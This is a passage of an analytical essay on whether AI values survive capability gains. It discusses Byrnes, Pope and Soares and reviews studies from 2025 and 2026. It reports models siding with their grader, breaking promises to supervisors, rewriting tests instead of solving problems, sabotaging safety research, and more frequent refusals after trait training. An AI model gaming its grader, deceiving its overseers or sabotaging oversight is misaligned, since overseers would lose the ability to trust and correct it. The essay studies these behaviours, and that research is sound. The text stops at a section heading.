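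In May 2026, a general-purpose model at OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a kind of grid. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* explains that this differs from most earlier discoveries by AI because the result is true and not trivial, people had tried and failed to find it, and OpenAI had not built the model for this problem. Within days, Google DeepMind announced that another system had settled nine more of Erdős's problems, with proofs that a computer could check.

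OpenAI published ten more results in the summer. One was on a problem that Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student (*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, 2026). The August essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) called such results stunning but described AI models as still "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academic mathematicians.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so it solved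 or made progress on about 9% of them.

These results are not in the text that the models learned from, so a model trained on human writing can do more than repeat what people know. A defender of the one-time-harvest argument can reply that the models combined existing methods in ways that nobody had tried. That reply may be partly right. In *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* (2026), a mathematician who complained about missing references wondered whether the model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that OpenAI couldn't identify the right sources, though OpenAI might also have been careless.

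But accepting this reply means giving up premise 3. If the discoveries could be made by combining methods from thousands of papers, models kept drawing new gains from human text long after they were first trained on it. The reply also makes premise 4 harder to defend, because nobody knows how many more discoveries could be made this way. The October manuscripts show that the reserve in mathematics contained at least several hundred results. They don't show that it is anywhere near as large as the one early humans opened up, or that other subjects have one like it.

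### How much depends on checkable proofs

Mathematics is the subject in which both Pope and Byrnes expected AI to be able to improve without people. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the October papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Developers can use the same kind of check in training to reward correct proofs that no person has seen. Some discoveries are even easier to check. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that a counterexample found with AI to the conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

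More than half of the October papers had no such code, so their correctness depends on the judgement of the model or its readers. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026), an article in The Decoder, reports that the unit distance result was also checked by people, nine outside mathematicians. A model that can write a correct proof in ordinary prose must be fairly good at rejecting its own bad ideas, even if it learned that skill on problems with checkable answers. This is some evidence of the discernment Byrnes has in mind, at least within mathematics. But people had chosen the problems, many of them decades earlier, so the model didn't have to judge which questions were worth asking.

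A reliable check doesn't guarantee fast progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found by August that discoveries had sped up in mathematics and in the search for software security flaws. It found no clear acceleration in seven other series, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, data compression and the speed of training a small language model. Progress in all seven is easy to measure, and AI had contributed to at least two of them. These series are an obvious place to look for a sudden, general gain in AI's ability to make discoveries.

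### Whether models accumulate what they discover

The mathematics of 2026 provides the least evidence about accumulation. A model that receives 4,000 problems in separate prompts doesn't get better at the last one by solving the first. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes said models could accumulate ideas only during training or within the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. He thinks the context window is a poor substitute for changing the weights.

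Byrnes defended this view in March 2026 in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion that followed. He imagines a language model whose training data contain nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, or anything that depends on it. He predicts that if the model were given several textbooks on the subject in its context window, it could not answer hard questions that go beyond them. A student could do so after some weeks, because her brain would change as she learned, and sentences that had looked like gibberish would begin to make sense. The model's weights stay the same, so it starts as a beginner each time it produces a word. It also has only a fixed number of layers in which to process matrices, then matrix multiplication, and then everything that builds on them.

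One commenter replied that a model can write down its conclusions and reread them, which lets it continue reasoning for any number of steps. It might also learn to write explanations suited to the way it reads. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook, and no textbook could explain the whole subject to a beginner in one pass. The commenter also doubted that AI needs to learn anything as deep as linear algebra on the job, because AI research offers many easy improvements that use ideas the models already have. This is a strong argument that AI can speed up AI research, but it doesn't show that a model could found a new science.

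Nobody has tried the experiment with linear algebra, and the results since March don't settle the dispute. Byrnes had said that language models, despite their achievements in mathematics, were not coming up with useful new conceptual frameworks, and solving an old problem doesn't require one. In an interview early in 2026, he allowed that a model might invent a single important concept, but doubted that it could then build on it for months without changes to its weights.

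Models can also accumulate knowledge from one version to the next. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory and longer context windows will make written notes quite useful over 2026 and 2027, though some models still treat every old note as important. Developers can go further and train each new model on what earlier ones discovered, much as human culture builds on earlier discoveries. Each new model can therefore learn from a larger written record during pretraining than the last, and that record now includes work by AI, such as OpenAI's October manuscripts.

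Byrnes doubts that this would work for long without people. He expects a model trained on its own conclusions to get worse over time, because it would also learn its mistakes, and those would lead to more. This is the problem of convincing mistakes in Pope's loop. In mathematics, proof checkers can remove such mistakes before the next model learns from them. Economics and military strategy have nothing comparable, so models could add to the record in those fields for years without anyone being sure it was improving. Byrnes expects a new kind of learning algorithm to overcome this eventually, since human brains manage it somehow. Until one does, the evidence for gains beyond the human record is strong in mathematics and much weaker in subjects where no one can easily check the answers.

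## What happens to trained values when a system keeps learning on its own

A system that makes discoveries gains new options. Suppose an AI that runs a hospital's appointments has the goal of a short waiting list, while the hospital wants patients treated. At first the AI can only open extra clinics, fill cancelled slots and move patients between doctors. Each of these shortens the list by getting people treated sooner, so the AI does what the hospital would want. A year later it learns that patients give up when the referral form is long. A longer form shortens the list more than any extra clinic does, so the AI, whose goal has not changed, lengthens the form.

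In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. The distribution is the range of situations a system meets. It often shifts for outside reasons, as when the climate cools and an animal's habits stop working. Sometimes a species changes its own surroundings, as burrowing animals gradually change the soil they live in. A system capable of autonomous learning would continually shift its own distribution, because each discovery adds options, some of which lead to more discoveries.

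Anyone who defends the sharp left turn without the evidence from evolution has to explain why a leap in ability and a failure of values would happen together. Self-generated shifts are one reason, because the discoveries that make a system more capable also give it options that nobody tested. But this is true however fast the discoveries come, and if they come slowly enough, the hospital has time to notice the long form and correct the AI.

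### Separate training runs

Pope's point about separate training runs applies to human history, even though that history looks like a huge self-generated shift. Ancestral and modern people are different learners who grew up on different data, not one trained learner moved to a new setting. Similarly, if somebody trained one copy of a network on English and another on Japanese, the Japanese copy would not have forgotten English, because it never learned it.

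Pope also thinks the gap between human values and fitness was easy to predict, because none of the brain's learning signals measures fitness. He thinks learning within one person's lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution is, though he adds that this is a very low bar.

People do live through shifts of this kind. A woman born in 1930 was an adult, with her values already formed, when the contraceptive pill and the internet arrived. Her habits probably changed a lot, and her attachment to her family much less. That is mildly encouraging, but she didn't invent those technologies, and no one has lived through the whole change from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

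### The story of Ev

Byrnes meant his thought experiment about the demigod Ev to resemble AI training more closely than natural selection does. He compares the human genome to the code a programmer writes, and a person's learning from birth onwards to the training that the code runs, so Ev stands for the programmer.

Ev works 100,000 years ago. She wants each human to do roughly what is best for that person's own inclusive genetic fitness, given how everyone else behaves. She gives humans brains that learn, then has to decide what those brains will find rewarding. She adds pain so that people avoid injury. To get them to eat sugary food, she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and makes its signal rewarding, depending on how hungry the person is. She adds a liking for novelty and beauty so that they explore. She tests the design on groups of humans in Africa, adjusts it until they do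 well, and leaves.

The designer comes back in 2025. All the drives she gave people are still there, since people still like sweet things, eat when they are hungry and enjoy sex. Byrnes thinks she would be astonished anyway. People now satisfy their drive to explore by staying indoors and playing video games. Some people care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Others disliked parts of her design and changed them, taking Ozempic for appetite, Adderall for attention and hormones to prevent pregnancy.

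Early humans in Africa had never heard of genetic fitness, but they behaved almost as if they were trying to maximize it. The fact that they didn't actually want it mattered far more once humans could remake their surroundings. Byrnes says that if people did want it, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

Byrnes also thinks these changes have a direction. Ice cream, social media and fentanyl all satisfy people's drives more directly than anything Ev's test groups encountered. An individual can resist such things, as Byrnes does in not wanting to take cocaine, however rewarding it might be, but cultures often seem to drift toward them over the generations. He worries that people's social drives, which he thinks underlie their most cherished values, could be satisfied this way next, because companies have begun to offer artificial friends. An AI with similar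 drives might drift in the same way.

### What the story repairs

The story removes some of the differences between human history and AI development, but not all of them.

| | Natural selection | Ev | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the rewards deliberately | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests the design in advance | No | Yes, in one environment | Yes |
| Describes the intended goal to the learner | No | No | Yes, at length |
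| Corrects the learner afterwards | Only through who has descendants | No | Yes, if they keep watching |

The story also weakens the objection about separate training runs. The learner that Ev leaves behind is humanity as a whole, and each generation learns from a world that earlier generations have changed. An AI that kept updating its own weights would be in a similar position, because each month's discoveries would become part of the next month's training data. Pope says different data produce different values. For such an AI, this is part of the danger, because its developers would have chosen only its initial data.

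His objection still applies to anyone who uses the story to predict how one person's *settled* values will carry over to new situations, because everyone in the story formed their values afresh. So the kind of AI matters. A model with fixed weights can encounter new options, as the hospital's AI does, but it doesn't form new values from them.

The story does little to answer the point that developers give an AI far more guidance than Ev gave humans. Ev supplied a few crude drives and never told humans about fitness. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed some of what language models learn from: millions of personal anecdotes with other people's reactions, judges' decisions, thousands of philosophy books, and long debates about how AI should behave. Some developers also write explicit specifications.

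Byrnes replies that Ev's mistakes look obvious only in hindsight. Her choice of a taste for sweetness made sense for the foods available at the time, and an inventive AI will think of far more options than its programmers can check. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but a system that already understands what its designers meant, and cares about it, has a better chance of handling them well.

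Ev was also absent for 100,000 years, or about 5,000 generations. Byrnes admits that close supervision would make a real difference. He has less confidence in testing before release, because he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind from the inside, yet has very little idea what humanity will be like in the future.

### Whether Ev should be pleased

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts humans as a success by evolution's standard. He notes that the feared result of misaligned AI is human extinction, which would score zero by human standards. The corresponding result for evolution would be a species that became too intelligent to bother reproducing and died out. If that were common, he argues, we should find traces of it, such as the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or by the ancestors of elephants, but there are none.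 He adds that some people consciously pursue reproductive fitness, and their genes would become more common if everyone else stopped having children.

The absence of ruins from other species is weak evidence, because humans are the only species known to have become intelligent enough to build a city. Their survival so far would be unsurprising even if half of all such species eventually died out.

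Some commenters also rejected Cannell's measure of success, because natural selection favours genes that become more common *relative* to their rivals, even if the species suffers. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 2% more offspring than other animals, but every animal has 5% fewer offspring once the whole population carries it. The gene will spread to everyone, and a previously stable population will then shrink by about 3% per generation, since 1.02 × 0.95 = 0.969. Cannell answered that the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans aren't a failure by it.

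That answer deals with extinction, but Soares makes a different comparison, by which humans can be a worrying precedent even if they are a success by Cannell's measure. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he says that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value. He argues that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Such an AI might keep some people alive and comfortable, much as a couple might have one child, but use nearly all its other resources for its own projects.

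Katja Grace defends the human record on broader grounds in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2024). She argues that natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and even rocks at the bottom of mountains. By that standard humanity may be doing astonishingly well, because it might survive for a very long time and spread to other galaxies. It would do so with urges that suited life 200,000 years ago and could easily have failed in the modern world.

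One commenter replied that surviving and spreading are useful for almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that people want to do both. I think this is the strongest reply to Grace, and it also counts against Cannell.

An AI with almost any goal would also be good at continuing to exist, so that ability should not reassure people who built it for a different purpose.

Byrnes thinks the story doesn't determine whether Ev should be pleased. Suppose people replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule that never caused cancer. Ev would be content if she had wanted genes of any kind to spread, but horrified if she had wanted DNA specifically. She would have designed the same humans either way. AI developers may likewise have no settled view about situations they have never imagined, and then an AI couldn't work out what to do even from a perfect record of their intentions.

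### Pope's 88 pairs

Pope prefers to judge AI by evidence from AI. He asks whether, if AI systems speed up AI research, the resulting improvements will break the methods developers use to align models. He considers eight of these methods, including reinforcement learning from people's ratings, Constitutional AI (in which a model revises text according to written principles), supervision of a model's reasoning as well as its answers, and tests of a model's behaviour that another model writes. He compares them with eleven advances in capability, such as a better balance between model size and training data, storing numbers with fewer bits, and letting a model look things up in a database.

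Pope expects no catastrophic conflict in any of these 88 pairs, even though the researchers behind the eleven advances weren't trying to keep alignment methods working. He does expect some friction. A model that looks things up might need different settings for reinforcement learning, and its behaviour would be harder to analyse, but ordinary engineering could deal with both problems. His main exception is research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal structure, because a new type of network may need new tools.

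Pope urges researchers to test these predictions by picking a method and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the method less effective. Even good results would leave self-generated shifts largely untested, because most of the eleven advances make training cheaper or more stable, and none lets a model keep making discoveries after its developers stop supervising it.

Mowshowitz objected that Pope's evidence came from models of similar ability, whereas the concern is that the methods will fail on much more capable ones. He granted that it was some evidence, since conflicts among present techniques would have been bad news. Pope answered that he was asking only whether AI-driven research would cause misalignment *by itself*. He acknowledged that it might still produce more capable systems that became misaligned for another reason. Mowshowitz accepted that he had read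 the claim too broadly, but wondered what the analysis was for if it didn't suggest that future methods would keep working as AI advanced.

Pope's narrower claim is plausible, because if AI researchers do the same kind of work as human researchers, only faster, there is no obvious reason for their improvements to be worse for alignment. But Soares's prediction is about the further reason, which the 88 pairs don't cover.

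### Models that refine their own training data

Pope worries more about AI systems that keep improving the data they learn from. He thinks models get their values mostly from data, so replacing the algorithm that updates a model's weights would hardly affect how nice it is, while replacing its data could affect this a great deal. He still considers the risk manageable, because training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances, and present methods already work on models trained on a huge variety of internet text.

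He is less sure about what happens over many rounds, when new models learn from the output of earlier ones. If each round preserves 99% of some good disposition and nothing restores the rest, only about 60% is left after 50 rounds. Developers who compared each model with the one before would see a change of just 1%, which they could easily mistake for noise, so they would do better to compare each new model with the original.

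Pope and Byrnes nearly agree here, because an AI that chooses its own training data is already changing what it learns from. Pope himself says that this route resembles human cultural development more than AI-driven research does.

### Keeping people in the loop

One reason for optimism that Byrnes discusses is that people may approve every step. A hospital manager who had to approve each new idea would reject the longer form. Byrnes accepts that this would prevent the problem if people and AI always understood the situation in the same way and people kept correcting the AI. He doubts it will last, because he expects people to eventually build systems that can work through the whole cycle of discovery alone. Most of OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 came from single prompts, so people chose the problems and read the answers but took no part in the steps between.

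Some developers hope that AI will do much of the alignment work. Byrnes can imagine AI tools making alignment researchers perhaps 50% more productive, but he thinks a tenfold gain would require the kind of autonomous system that the research is supposed to make safe. METR estimates that by 2026 AI had raised Anthropic's rate of progress about 80% above its historical level. That estimate concerns AI development in general, but it suggests that AI can help alignment researchers substantially before it can make them ten times as productive.

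A commenter suggested that people could ask an AI what would happen under each plan and then use their own judgement. Byrnes replied that the AI would still have to decide what was relevant, what to leave out and which comparisons to draw. He argues that nobody is really in control if the AI has all the understanding and the person has all the good taste.

Another commenter expected people to keep up with AI progress because it takes so much computation. The commenter cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computation needed for pretraining rises with the 20th power of the desired accuracy. A 10% improvement would then take almost seven times (1.1²⁰) as much computation, and developers could study each slightly better model before building the next. Byrnes answered that autonomous learning is a different kind of progress, which doesn't depend on adding computation.

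### Doing better than Ev

Developers might also avoid Ev's mistake by giving an AI the intended goal explicitly. The commenter who argued that goals based on concepts carry over further than goals based on sensations says Ev's humans got the sensation-based kind because a genome has little room for information. It can specify a reward for sweetness but not one for human flourishing. A trained model, however, already has a concept of human flourishing. In one proposal, developers would get the model to think about that concept and then adjust its motivational system to value whatever it was thinking about.

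Byrnes says only that such plans are not completely certain to end in human extinction. The goal would have to survive every later change in the AI's ideas without further correction, and human history offers no precedent, because Ev never fixed a learned concept as a permanent goal. New discoveries can show that one concept covers two different things. Death seemed clear until machines could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working, and doctors then had to decide whether death meant the end of heartbeat or of brain function.

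The commenter also thinks that training will have given the AI goals that nobody wrote down, and that these will compete with the explicit one. The commenter compares the AI to a teenager deciding which of their own drives and their parents' ideals to keep.

Byrnes mentions that developers could try to give AI social and moral drives that resemble human ones, then accept whatever it came to want after learning and reflection, which would avoid the need to predict the outcome. People already hand the future to each new generation without knowing what it will value, and most are content to do so. Byrnes doesn't think present training methods produce such drives by default.

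### Whether reflection unsettles goals

The remaining hope is that an AI's good motives will persist. An AI that wants to help design a protein would then use its inventiveness on the protein, not on finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. People do look for new ways to satisfy their drives. For example, someone who used to climb hills for the view may now get the same pleasure from a video game. Byrnes asks how developers could make an AI inventive about its task without making it inventive about what it wants.

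He also doubts that obedient AI would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and he thinks its risks far outweigh its benefits. An AI that followed its users' preferences would help with that research. An AI that tried to talk its users out of it would be relying on its own judgement, so its good behaviour could no longer come just from doing what people want.

Soares is more pessimistic about whether motives will persist. Holden Karnofsky summarized an exchange with him in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). Soares thinks there are deep reasons why training an AI to do research that really advances a field, including alignment research, would be dangerous by default. By Byrnes's account, Soares argues that such research requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider what it is and what it wants.

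A commenter on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* described spending several weeks trying to prove a mathematical result and then becoming convinced that it was false. A good researcher in that position asks why the result had seemed worth proving and whether something else would serve the same purpose. An AI that can do this can also ask what its own goals are for. Working out what one "really wants" is useful for almost any project, but it is dangerous if nobody has a specific reason to expect that an AI's answer will match what people want.

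Karnofsky disagrees with Soares about how likely this is to go wrong. Byrnes is undecided. For now he considers the outcome neither fine by default nor doomed, and he would want to know how the AI worked and how it had learned to make discoveries. Reflection can correct behaviour as well as disrupt it. If the hospital's AI wanted a short waiting list only as a way to get patients treated, asking what the list was for would lead it to shorten the form again. If it wanted a short list for its own sake, asking the same question would only help it find better ways to deter patients.

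## What experiments on models in 2025 and 2026 show about values and capability gains

A proper test of the sharp left turn would measure how well one model family handled unfamiliar tasks, and how closely it followed the values its developers intended, before and after a gain in capability. Researchers would also vary the source of the gain. One copy might get more pretraining, another more reinforcement learning and a third new tools, until all three had improved by about the same amount. If all three copies then followed the intended values less closely, the extra capability would be the likely cause. If only the copy with more reinforcement learning did, the training method would be a better explanation.

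Each measurement also needs familiar tasks for comparison. Suppose a model solves 80% of familiar tasks and 60% of unfamiliar ones, so 75% of its ability carries over. It behaves well on 95% of familiar tasks and 90% of unfamiliar ones, so about 95% of its good behaviour carries over. After a capability gain, it solves 90% of familiar tasks and 85% of unfamiliar ones, but behaves well on 98% and 65%. The share of its ability that carries over has risen from 75% to 94%, while the share of its good behaviour that does so has fallen from 95% to 66%. Soares predicts this pattern, and developers who tested only familiar tasks would miss it because both scores improve on those tasks.

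A fair test would also account for misbehaviour that the weaker model wasn't capable of. A model that can't find the file with the answers will never copy them, so the absence of copying is weak evidence about its values.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 carried out parts of this design. None of them isolates the source of a capability gain.

### Siding with the grader during one training run

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) followed a single model through its reinforcement learning to find out whether it was learning to do what its developers intended or what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewarded. An earlier example of this problem is from 2022, when researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin and it instead learned to run to the right, which worked as long as the coin was there.

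A model that follows its grader looks exactly like a well-aligned one until the grader rewards something the developers don't want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, in which OpenAI's grader rewarded one style of code and OpenAI's leadership wanted another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. The difference between the two copies' code shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership. The documents never described how an AI responded to either one, so the model had no example to imitate.

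In early trials, the team had taught the model about only one party at a time, which gave misleading results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain way of building lists. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and changed its code, so it seemed to be trying to please lawmakers. Setting two parties against each other removed this confusion. When tested on models trained to please a known party, the improved method nearly always identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

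The team then tested four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed only at capability and left out safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with the leadership, users or European law. The model's choices changed much less between checkpoints when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever they learned from the documents.

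In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

| | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
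| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. But when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Developers whose grader did reward honesty would have seen the rate of broken promises fall from 24% to 9%, with no sign that the improvement depended on this belief.

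These percentages don't describe o3 as the public used it, because the run had no safety training. Both sets of documents also made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Without safety training, there was no attempt to instil the values that Soares expects to fail, so the result is limited evidence about his prediction.

Højmark and colleagues' study records what happened to one model's values as a known kind of training continued, and no other study does this better. But it didn't compare how far values and abilities carried over, and it covered one run, mostly on short programming tasks. The change also looks gradual. It was nearly continuous on two of the four main coding tests and uncertain on the other two. Four checkpoints are too few to rule out a jump between them, but the results don't suggest one.

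*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The o3 result may therefore depend on something about OpenAI's training, or the documents may not have changed Olmo's beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could have either explanation.

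They did find the effect in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had rewarded for passing coding tests by any means. Both had learned to rewrite the tests instead of solving the problems. The shift towards the grader's preferred style grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b started cheating more readily. Similar training can evidently change two models' values by very different amounts.

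### Why more varied training might favour the grader

More varied training could help a model learn the intended goal, because it exposes more conflicts between that goal and its rivals, but it could also make the model more likely to seek reward instead. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that if the amount of computation stays the same, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

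Suppose, for example, that developers spread 10,000 training steps evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 steps of practice. If they use 1,000 kinds instead, it gets 10. The strategy of working out what the grader wants and supplying it can get practice on all 10,000 steps either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training allows reasoning about reward to prevail even when it starts out very rare. The variety needed forms nearly a straight line when plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

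Developers use varied training to get a model's abilities to carry over to new tasks. If varied training also spreads reward-seeking, the same change in training could produce both the leap in capabilities and the failure of values. That would give defenders of the sharp left turn a reason why the two would happen together, which their argument needs.

But trying to do what the developers intend also works everywhere. Varied tasks give a model as much practice at this as at reward-seeking, and the two strategies earn different scores only where the grader makes mistakes. If the grader is right on 99% of those 10,000 steps, only 100 of them favour reward-seeking. That may still be enough to teach it, especially if the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, but the danger then depends on the quality of the grader as well as the variety of the tasks. Apollo Research tested the framework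 on several training setups, but the framework could be right about how traits spread even if more varied training has not made any released model seek reward.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly almost everywhere, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a small set of examples) to write code with security holes. The models then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the experiment's most informative control, in which the researchers presented nearly the same code as material for a security course and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

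The control suggests that the models learned something about purpose as well as code. One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about who would write them. Code with security holes written for a class probably comes from a teacher, but someone who competently hides the same holes in a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways, so the model becomes more like that person in everything it does.

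The later experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* support this explanation. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity, already present before fine-tuning, that corresponds to a kind of character. When they removed the pattern throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects also made broad misalignment worse, as one would expect if variety favours traits that apply across subjects.

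These results count against any simple claim that trained values don't generalize. Training on a few thousand examples of bad code changed how models answered questions about unrelated subjects. The results support the worry that training will instil the wrong values and that those values will then generalize very well. But the models gained no general ability, so the results can't show how such a gain affects the values a model already has.

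Researchers have also studied how predictable the effect is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning could help predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards. None of the training schedules they tried reduced the broad misalignment while teaching the narrow task equally well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether the spread of misalignment is surprising, given how the original model represents the training examples and the later questions. If it isn't, developers could look for the danger before training, which would make it easier to intervene in time.

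On the usual measurements, a model that has merely become worse at answering questions can also look like one whose values have changed, because a confused model gives strange answers and a judge may count some of them as malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores for emergent misalignment change substantially with the choice of judge or cut-off, and that they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its own benchmark pairs each harmful set of examples with a matching harmless one, and it reports capability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour. Such controls matter here because a general loss of ability is nearly the reverse of a sharp left turn, in which capabilities improve.

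In one experiment, a new skill and a broad failure of values did appear together. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe it in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was rewarded. At about the point where the model learned to cheat reliably, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety research. The timing fits Soares's prediction, but the new skill was itself a kind of misbehaviour, so a model that suddenly became better at chemistry might show no such change. Instructions that openly permitted the cheating during training also reduced the spread to other misbehaviour, just as the security course did for bad code.

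### Whether good traits spread in the same way

In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour could spread as widely as bad behaviour does. They wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in 12 fields. In one conversation, a manager wants to update the software of hundreds of warehouse robots within the hour so their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer is to suggest a safer way to impress the visitor, or at most to update a few robots that are charging.

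Two copies of the same starting model received the same amount of reinforcement learning. One got only the standard training, while the other had 5% of that training replaced with conversations that rewarded good traits. The second copy did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and 3 showed a significant decline.

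A stricter version used only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40%. When the team kept the varied conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead of good traits, it found no significant improvement. So the improvement came from what the team rewarded, not just from the subjects of the conversations.

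The study also measured ability, which makes it the closest thing to a proper test so far.

| Test | Standard training | With 5% good-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Realistic software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% |

The difference in mathematics could be chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Better values therefore came with no visible loss of ability. It is odd that conversations about honesty and risk would improve programming by seven points. Perhaps a model that cheats less on its training exercises learns more from them, though the team didn't test this.

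Some of the improvement in behaviour came from refusing more often. The model with good-trait training refused requests in 23.9% of the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the standard model, and its refusals in everyday conversation rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. It still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when neither model refused. The gains were smaller on the 16 tests that drew on material from real users, averaging 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, or the training may have helped most on problems that resemble a benchmark.

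The model with good-trait training was also harder to push into bad behavior. Instructions to act as a careless medical adviser lowered its average score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the standard model. In another experiment, fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice lowered scores on three general alignment tests by an average of 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning and 0.10 for the one with good-trait training. This second comparison can't show whether the protection came from the good-trait training or from reinforcement learning in general.

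In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien repeated the main result on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training conversations weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

This evidence is a problem for the view that trained values are bound to be shallow. Good behaviour in medical conversations carried over to programming, where the failures look completely different. This also fits the explanation of emergent misalignment, since we would expect a model that takes on the character of a conscientious doctor to be conscientious elsewhere. But the experiment compared two models of nearly the same ability, not a weak model and a much stronger successor. The team also chose the reward for each trait and could judge the answers. The result shows that developers can get good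 behaviour to spread across subjects, but not that it would survive a large gain in capability.

Two other findings bear more directly on this question, and they point in opposite directions. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work by Kutasov and colleagues, who trained a model on documents explaining *why* certain behaviour is good. This worked better than training on examples of the behaviour alone, and some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Soares's prediction also has values coming first and further training afterwards. But Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against scheming carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders. If more capable models are usually more aware of their graders, the same training might carry over less well in them.

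### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

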